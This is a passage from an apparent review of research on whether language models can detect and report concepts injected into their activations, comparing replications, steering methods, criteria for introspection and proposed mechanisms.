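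Qwen's stated confidence varied even though its answer did not. Its confidence averaged 0.858 on control trials and 0.620 on intervention trials, and distinguished the two with the AUROC of 0.647 mentioned earlier. Ferrara selected this as the largest of eight such estimates without correcting for the selection, but the 95% interval, 0.572 to 0.723, is well above chance (0.5). The interval treats answers to the same benchmark question as independent, so it is probably too narrow. The signal may also reflect only a general loss of confidence when something disturbs the model. Even so, information about the intervention reached Qwen's output, and an equivalence test on the yes-or-no answers could not have detected it.

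Ferrara's design could have kept the answers constant. He sampled at temperature 0, which can hide a substantial chance of a "yes" answer. He also required answers in a fixed data format, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B.

Ferrara also intervened differently from Lindsey. He zeroed activations, weakened attention heads or suppressed features, whereas Lindsey added the vector of a recognisable concept. When the added vector was random, even Opus 4.1 reported it on only 9 of 100 trials, and only at a high strength. Ferrara's models have between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters. Opus 4.1 is probably far larger, though Anthropic doesn't publish its size. Ferrara's null result and Lindsey's positive one can therefore both be right.

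### A signal that sampled answers hide

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues show how easily an experimenter could mistake a model that rarely reports an injection for one that can't detect it. They switched the injection off before questioning their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then measured the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers. With a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%.

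An 80% chance of detecting that difference by sampling, at statistical significance, would require about 39,000 trials with an injection and 39,000 without, so a replication of ordinary size would have reported a null result.

They then applied the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as though that layer were the last. Under injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, at close to 100% in some conditions. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so the strong signal in the earlier layers hardly affected the model's answer.

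With the addition of a document about how a model could access its earlier states and the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability of "yes" was now 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Simple compliance with the document can't explain the gap, because it would have raised both figures. The 39.9% is an average probability, not a share of sampled answers. If every concept gave about 40%, an experimenter working at temperature 0 would still record no detections.

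The team tested 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of accompanying text. With the plain description, accuracy (the average of the rates of correct yes and correct no answers) ranged from 42% to 70%, depending on the accompanying text. The best prompt, which reached 84%, asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and came with meaningless filler text. That question may be easier because an injected concept probably is more salient, so the model can answer correctly without detecting that anyone intervened.

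The document that helped Qwen-32B lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because false positives rose to 97%. Researchers running a replication on Llama would have concluded that it can't do the task if they added the document because it had helped Qwen, and that it can if they used the plain prompt.

Part of the signal may come from uncertainty, because injection also moved answers to confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 points. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. This makes a general reaction to disturbance a less likely explanation, and is another reason to expect little from Ferrara's interventions, which carried no chosen concept.

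With the helpful document, the model could also choose the injected concept from a list of nine, but its accuracy varied widely by concept. In the readings at layer 62, accuracy was 99.7% when the injected concept was "programming" and 0.2% when it was "bread". "Programming" was also the most common choice overall, at 43%, so its high score partly reflects a preference for that answer. A replication limited to bread and cats would have found no ability to identify concepts.

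### Steering methods in other models

The same unevenness appears in steering, where researchers change a model's internal computation to change its output and don't need the model to report anything. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods on up to 36 open models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had used only a few models.

One of the methods, DoLa, tries to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama, and Da Silva and colleagues found an error in how it combined the scores. On one measure of truthfulness, correcting the error reduced Llama 7B's score with DoLa from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa. Of the nine other models, only Pythia improved clearly, from 0.37 to 0.52,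 while Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The original result was therefore partly wrong, and the remaining improvement was specific to a few models.

Function vectors failed for a different reason. To make one, an experimenter shows a model several examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averages the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Adding the result to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task anyway. Da Silva and colleagues counted how many combinations of model and task reached at least 90% of the accuracy that five examples in the prompt would give:

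| Method | Combinations reaching 90% |
|---|---|
| Function vectors, settings close to the original | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings for each combination | 52% |
| Task vectors, a related method, best layer | 35% |

A replication with the usual settings would have missed more than half of the combinations that could work. In Mistral-7B, the vector for naming capital cities did nothing until it included 128 attention heads, whereas about ten had been enough in the original study's model. The 52% is probably too high, because the search tried 64 settings of strength and number of heads at every layer and seems to have chosen the best on the same 50 word pairs that measured success. Even after this search, nearly half of the combinations failed, so settings alone can't explain the failures. The team also compared model architectures and found no pattern that explained them.

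Steering with sparse autoencoders replicates more easily in selected examples than in general. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to try to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Steering worked best in the middle layers, made the output chaotic in early layers, and had little effect in late layers.

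Another feature, in layer 29, was also labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff". Suppressing it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin", so the steering worked even though the label was wrong. Someone who tested only whether the feature controls talk of coffee might report either a success or a failure, depending on the prompt. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

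### The replications side by side

| Test | Measure | Trials | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test, Llama 3.1 405B | All four of Lindsey's conditions | 400 injection, 80 control | No successes, no false positives |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Yes to an injection, coherent answers only | 821 per setting before exclusions, 50 control | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer |
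| *Mechanisms*, Gemma3-27B | Yes to an injection | 50,000, on 500 concepts | 38.2% on average |
| Singh and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | Yes to an injection | 250 answers for each of 32 concepts | No reports |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | Accuracy, from the probability of "yes" | 9 concepts, 3 versions of each vector | About 55% with the plain prompt, 88.6% with the document |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Probability of "yes" under injection | 9 concepts, 10 versions of each vector | 0.3% with the plain prompt, 39.9% with the document |
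| Ferrara, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | Report of any change | 11,216 pairs | AUROC 0.5007 |
| Ferrara, eight models | Report of any change | 508 pairs | d-prime 0.00 |
| Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors | 90% of five-example accuracy | 11 tasks, 50 word pairs each | 20% of combinations with default settings, 52% with the best |

Two models have each given both a null and a positive result, so differences between models can't explain either disagreement. For Llama 3.1 405B, one test required a correct name and the other required only a yes. For Qwen2.5-72B, detection was weak with a plain prompt and strong with an added document. The quickest way to resolve the Llama disagreement would be to score both sets of answers by both criteria, which needs no new trials.

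## When is an occasional effect a capability?

The conflicting results for Llama 3.1 405B come from two reasonable criteria that support different claims. Claims about concept injection range from "injection changes the model's answers" to "the model can introspect", and each needs its own evidence.

### Six claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Injection changes the model's answers | A difference between injection and control trials that neither luck nor the search for a good setting can explain |
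| The model tells injection from control | A hit rate above the false positive rate, without a similar rise in yes answers to other questions |
| The report responds to the claimed state | A different answer when something else is unusual, such as the prompt |
| The effect is general | Confirmation runs on new concepts, prompts and models |
| A known mechanism produces the report | Interventions on specific parts of the network that switch the report on and off as predicted |
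| The reports are reliable enough to use | Error rates measured in the conditions of use, including how rarely there is anything to report |

The order is only approximate, since a researcher can find the mechanism of an effect that occurs in just one model. A low hit rate is a direct problem only for the last claim. Even for that claim, the false positive rate can matter more, as the base-rate calculation showed.

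OLMo-3.1-32B shows why the first two claims are separate. After supervised fine-tuning, its hit rate was below its false positive rate, so injection changed its answers but made it less likely to report an injection.

How often a model correctly names the concept can't replace a comparison of its hit rate with its false positive rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports an identification rate of 4.6% for one variant of OLMo, whose hit rate was below its false positive rate. The official preference-trained version had a lower identification rate, 3.5%, but its hit rate was above its false positive rate, so ranking the two by identification rate would put the wrong model first.

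### What different researchers require

Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of its own state meets four criteria:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because it learned to say so is accurate but not grounded.
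3. **Internality.** The state influences the description from inside the network, and the model doesn't infer it from its own earlier words.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers some fact about its state before or while it reports it, instead of turning the state directly into words.

In his example for the fourth criterion, an experimenter stimulates a model's neurons so that the model tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and then adds "love" because of the stimulation. The answer is accurate, but the model could have given it without recognising the thought.

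Lindsey states that he does not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly, and his evidence for it is indirect. A push towards the word "love" doesn't by itself answer whether an unexpected thought is present, so he argues that a correct yes requires the model to also represent, in some way, that its state is unusual. He also treats introspective awareness as a matter of degree, and a model may have it for only some of its states and in only some contexts.

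*Mechanisms* sets a much lower minimum, requiring only that the hit rate exceed the false positive rate. This is a sensible first test, but a general push towards answering yes would also pass it.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reveal. Concept injection meets this condition by design. The second, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state was altered". Every layer of a transformer takes activations as input, so using activations is not enough to meet this condition. They compare this with reflective programs, which can obtain descriptions of the values in their memory and act on them, while ordinary programs only use the values.

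*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes the access condition stricter by taking computation into account. As Singh and colleagues summarise the proposal, a model must report its state more reliably than an outsider could by any process that uses the same amount of computation or less.

### Causal bypassing

Grounding is hard to establish because an intervention can make a model's self-report accurate by a route that doesn't pass through the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, suppose researchers train a model to make risky choices, and it then describes itself as fond of risk. The training may have taught the model both the habit and the description, without making the description depend on the habit.

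They first thought only Lindsey's detection result effectively ruled out bypassing. A vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of an injection, so they saw no way for it to produce a report of one except through the altered state. Naming the concept is much weaker evidence because of concept leakage.

A reader objected that a model might claim to detect an injection only so that it can talk about the injected concept. The reader compared this to a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation. The playwright, who sees no aardvark himself, makes the patient say "yes" when asked whether he feels anything, because a yes lets the patient go on to mention an aardvark.

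Morris and Plunkett added a note accepting that detection might not avoid the problem after all. Lindsey answered this objection with the prompt that offered the model a concept of its choice, which gave similar results. The discussion also produced an idea for a harder test, in which the experimenter tells the model in the prompt that any injected thoughts will be about a particular concept, then injects a different one. If injection merely makes the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, that tendency would then favor answering no.

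### How a simple threshold device would score

Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the norm (length) of the activations exceeds a threshold. This rule is a useful test of the criteria because few people would call it introspective.

If an injected vector αv is perpendicular to the activations h, the new norm is

√(‖h‖² + ‖αv‖²)

Suppose the norm without an injection is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. With a threshold of 131, the device reports an alteration on about 0.1% of control trials. Injecting a perpendicular vector of length 74 pushes the norm past the threshold whenever it started above about 108, which happens on 21% of trials. The device therefore roughly reproduces Lindsey's headline rates. It can't name the concept, but a language model attached to it could get the name from the vector.

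| Criterion | Does the device pass? |
|---|---|
| Hit rate above the false positive rate | Yes |
| Accuracy | Yes, nearly all its reports are true when half the trials contain an injection |
| Grounding | Yes, without the injection the report would change |
| Internality | Yes, it reads activations and not words |
| Metacognitive representation | It passes Lindsey's indirect test, but whether it represents its state as unusual is open to dispute |
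| No causal bypassing | Yes, the injection affects the report only through the norm |
| Privileged access | Yes, the text gives no clue |
| Second-order computation | No, according to Singh and colleagues |

*Privileged Self-Access Matters* discusses a similar case, a shortcut to the value of a single neuron. Intuitively, this would not count as introspection, probably because the state is too low-level. The definition can be amended to exclude such states, and the same amendment could exclude a norm.

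The device could even pass Singh and colleagues' test with three possible answers, in which a model must tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. If injections raise the norm and manipulated prompts leave it unchanged, the device will never confuse the two. Singh and colleagues accept that a model could pass their test without any second-order computation. They offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

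They suggest three kinds of stronger evidence. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it, for example to lower the model's confidence in an answer. It should be separable from the cue that normally triggers it. To test whether the representation only detects a high norm, an experimenter would raise the norm without intervening, and intervene without raising it.

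Existing data make a pure norm detector unlikely. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and asked three small models which token it was. With concept vectors, the models chose the right token on 44% to 66% of trials. With random vectors of the same length, they did worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Lindsey's random vectors also worked poorly. But a detector that measures activations along certain directions, instead of their total length, could still fit all these results.

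### Can rare success reveal an ability?

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Lindsey reasons similarly when he says that models are capable of accurate self-reports, "even if this capability is inconsistently applied".

Rare success can be evidence of a capability. Suppose someone opens a four-digit combination lock at the first attempt on one visit in five. Guessing would work once in 10,000 attempts, so the person probably knows the code, even if they often enter it wrongly. But they might instead have a tool that sometimes springs the lock. The failures do little to weaken the case for some special means of entry, but identifying it would take more evidence than the successes provide. Similarly, a 20% hit rate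 with hardly any false positives shows that something in the model responds to injections, but controls are needed to establish what it is.

Researchers who credit a model with a capability can explain away every failure. If the model doesn't detect an injection, the layer may be wrong, the prompt may be unhelpful, or training may have taught the model to deny having thoughts. All of these happen, but a claim that a model can detect injections "in the right circumstances" is empty if those circumstances are defined only as the ones in which it succeeds.

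A testable claim specifies the circumstances in advance. For example, "Opus 4.1 detects at least 10% of common nouns, injected at this layer and at strength 2, with under 1% false positives" could turn out to be false. An explanation that blames an obstacle is also testable if it predicts the effect of removing that obstacle. Removing it should raise the hit rate by more than the false positive rate, on concepts that weren't used to find it. In *Latent Introspection*, an added document raised the hit rate by more than the false positive rate in one model but not in another. Weakening a model's tendency to refuse requests has also raised detection by much more than it raised false positives.

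Anyone who claims that a model has an ability should also say how many failed attempts to remove obstacles would count against the claim. Otherwise, the search for the right conditions never ends, and some combination will eventually look successful by luck.

### What the mechanism in Gemma adds

Claims about competence are easier to test when we know the mechanism, because we can then predict when the model will fail. *Mechanisms* looked for one in Gemma3-27B, mostly with vectors injected at layer 37 of 62. Besides attention heads, each layer has an MLP, which processes each token's numbers separately. The team replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering the hit rate from 39.0% to 24.2%.

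To look inside the MLPs, the team used transcoders, which are substitute networks that reproduce an MLP's output from a large dictionary of features. They found two groups of features that seem to work in sequence:

- **Gate features** promote the answer "no". The most important one is active when nothing has been injected and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the vector.
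- **Evidence carriers** sit in earlier layers, soon after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger, but only for some directions. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and together they suppress the gates.

In this account, a concept vector activates many weak evidence carriers, these turn down the gates, and the model stops giving its default "no".

The evidence for the gates is fairly strong. When the team returned the top-ranked gates to their control values during an injection, the hit rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Features that promote "yes" had no such effect. The team also started the model's answer with a claim to detect a thought and let the model name the concept. Returning the gates to their control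 values then lowered its accuracy at naming the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming depends much less on the gates than detection does.

The evidence for the carriers is weaker. Switching them all off at strength 4 roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, but the team had selected these features for their estimated effect on that gate, so some increase was likely. Switching off the top-ranked carriers reduced the hit rate only modestly, which the team attributes to many carriers each contributing a little.

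The account also explains a few of the failures. Injecting "monuments", which Gemma never detects, suppresses the main gate less than injecting "trees", which Gemma detects 97% of the time. But the overall correlation between the gate's activity and detection is only −0.23, so this gate alone accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection.

A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point along a single direction that makes Gemma say yes. To test this, the team took the direction from the average undetected concept to the average detected one and split each concept vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. They then swapped one of these parts with the matching part of a concept vector from the opposite group.

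| Concepts | Hit rate with the original vector | After swapping the part along the direction | After swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Usually missed | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Swapping the part along the single direction and swapping the remainder each closed about 40% to 50% of the gap between the two hit rates. If the direction explained everything, the first swap would have reversed the hit rates and the second would have had no effect. An imperfect estimate of the direction could leave some of its effect in the remainder, but a second way of estimating it gave similar results.

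The team also injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and its opposite, B − A. A detector that responds to one direction can be triggered by at most one of these, because if A − B points towards that direction, B − A points away from it. Both differences produced detection for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of usually detected concepts and 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of usually missed concepts.

This rules out a single linear direction as the full explanation, but not a mechanism that measures the size of a disturbance, since adding and subtracting a vector can disturb the model equally. The difference between 23.3% and 3.2% suggests that such a mechanism would have to be more sensitive to some directions than others. The evidence carriers would provide that sensitivity.

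### Why preference training matters

*Mechanisms* also investigated why OLMo began to distinguish injection from control only after preference training. The team took the checkpoint from just before this stage and trained copies of it on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or on variations of those data.

| Further training | Hit rate minus false positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
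| Standard preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Preference training with the pairs reversed | −21.8 |

The effect therefore seems to depend on learning from the contrast between the answers, and hardly at all on their subject. Removing any one subject area from the data left the effect in place, and training on any one area alone produced it to some degree. None of this training involved detecting injections, so OLMo is unlikely to have simply learned a response to the experiment.

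The pattern could also arise if injection just makes a model less certain of its default answer, as *Introspection or entropy?* proposed it may. A model that usually says yes without an injection would then say yes less often with one, and a model that usually says no would say yes more often. OLMo had a high false positive rate before preference training and almost none after it. Preference training might have changed only the default answer, which would have reversed the sign of the difference.

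Loss of confidence alone can't explain Gemma's highest hit rates, but it might explain the rates for other concepts, because many of the gates respond to negative answers in general, not just to questions about injections. If an injection also suppresses these gates when the question is about an unrelated topic, such as penguins, they are part of a general mechanism for answering no.

The role of preference training also depends on the task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of OLMo 3 32B, which has had no preference training, nine numbered sentences. They injected a vector into the activations for one sentence and asked the model which one it was. The model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. They had picked this setting after a search, and the injected vectors were four times as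 long as a typical activation vector. Accuracy was 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0. Still, a base model can evidently report where an injection happened, even if base models can't report whether one happened.

### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

The circuit in Gemma could be an elaborate version of the threshold device, in which many small detectors respond to a disturbance and the model's answer changes when their combined signal passes some level. Singh and colleagues argue that if an ordinary feature-detecting circuit explains a self-report, there is no reason to call the report introspective. A bimetallic strip bends with the temperature, but saying that it represents the temperature adds little unless something uses it to indicate the temperature.

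Zou and colleagues disagree. They count detecting a change inside the model as introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change, doesn't come from the model's own words, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. Their experiments support the last condition. In each model, they found a group of 32 attention heads that influences whether the model reports a position, and one or two later heads that help select the position. They then copied the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one token, and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the token from the later heads' run on about 38% to 40% of trials, and the token from the first group's run on 3% to 5%.

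The decision to report and the content of the report are partly separate, as they would be in a system that first registers a change and then describes it. But an alarm connected to a map of the building also works this way. The experiments show how the report comes about, while the two groups of researchers disagree about what counts as "introspection". Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they use a strong notion of introspection and that the studies they criticise define it more functionally. On other philosophical views, people know their own minds largely by inference, and that kind of introspection would be easier for a model to achieve.

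The disagreement matters most when someone wants to generalise. Success with injections is a reason to expect accurate reports about reasoning or goals if models have a general ability to examine their own processing, but not if they have only an anomaly detector.

Rubin and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Early in training, a linear probe identified the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were still at chance. Even when the model's weights were random, a probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. The trace of an injection is therefore so easy to find that a model may need little access to anything else to report it. As Rubin and colleagues acknowledge, the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same trace.

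*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) had recommended this kind of task because yes-or-no answers are misleading in small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, injection raised the "yes" score on both the detection question and factual questions, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.999. Asking where the injection was removes this bias towards "yes" without making the information harder to find.

Claims about mechanisms also need replication. *Mechanisms* found that no single attention head was critical in Gemma3-27B and that removing whole layers of attention had little effect. Zou and colleagues, however, found small groups of heads that controlled the reports, including in a smaller Gemma 3 model. Both accounts may be right, because the tasks differ and Zou and colleagues' task requires the model to carry information from one token to another, which is what attention does. *Make Mechanistic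 Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found both explanations partly correct, but the first two studies' methods had made them impossible to compare.

### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

Training that makes a model better at detecting injections may have elicited an ability the model already had or installed a new one. The improvement supports claims about the original model only if the ability was elicited.

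*Mechanisms* makes a good case for elicitation in Gemma, based on a trained bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that the team added to the output of one MLP on every trial. The training taught the model to report an injection and name the word, or to deny an injection when there was none. The vector raised the hit rate on new concepts by up to 74.7 points, and the best version also raised the identification rate by 54.7 points, without any false positives.

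The bias vector is the same on injection and control trials, so any information that distinguishes them must come from the rest of the network, which the training left unchanged. This makes it hard to see how the vector could have installed a complete detector.

The vector could still have put existing parts to a new use. The team concludes that it mainly amplifies components already involved in detection, but their analysis also found that it suppresses the most important gate and that later features take over much of the gate's role. The improved model may therefore detect injections partly by a different route, in which case its high hit rate is weaker evidence of how the original model works.

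More extensive training could more easily create an ability that the model did not already have. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B by adding about 31 million trainable parameters, 0.45% of the total. He trained the model on 40 concepts with five prompts, injecting each concept's vector only at the prompt's last token. Before training, the model detected and named the concept on 1 of 240 injection trials (0.4%). After training, it succeeded with 85% of 20 new concepts.

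These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.4% covers four injection strengths and the 85% covers only the best of them. Over all four strengths, the trained model succeeded on 70% of trials with new concepts, which is still a large improvement over 0.4%. The 85% is 17 successes in 20 trials, with a 95% interval of 64% to 95%. The trained model produced no false positives in 60 control trials, compared with 4 before training.

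The model's success with new concepts shows that it didn't just memorise 40 vectors. But it could have learned a general rule for spotting a large, unusual change at the last token, much like the threshold device. The original model showed no sign of a hidden ability, since it reported an injection less often on injection trials (1.2%) than on control trials (6.7%). Rivera claims that the trained model meets Lindsey's first three criteria, but does not claim that it has metacognitive representation.

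Fast learning isn't good evidence that training elicited an existing capability. Ferrara's copy of Qwen2.5-7B went from no reports to a perfect score after 800 examples, perhaps because the trace of an intervention is easy to find. Singh and colleagues exclude fine-tuned models from their study because training may install a mechanism for one task.

Transfer to something the training never covered is more informative. Singh and colleagues consider a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. The study trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between products on behalf of imaginary people. Each person gave a random weight to each of five attributes, such as price, and the training data included the choices but not the weights. When asked for the weights, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their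 choices. A second round of training, on accurate reports, also improved their reports of preferences that no training had instilled, in subjects that neither round had covered. The correlations for those preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

A rule for recognising altered activations couldn't produce this improvement. But the models might have stored facts about their own preferences and looked them up, instead of examining how they made a decision.

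Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, try to settle this by checking whether the decision and the report share a cause. They trained Qwen3-32B only on the choices. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they had not trained the model to report.

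They then used both versions as starting points and trained each on further characters, which gave 32 pairs of models. For every model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to the decisions and how much to the reports. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36.

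Grounding requires a shared mechanism, so this is the right kind of evidence. But the 32 pairs are not independent evidence about accurate reporting in general. All the accurate models started from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from another, so anything else that changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could also have produced the difference. More characters would narrow the interval, but removing this problem requires separate training runs.
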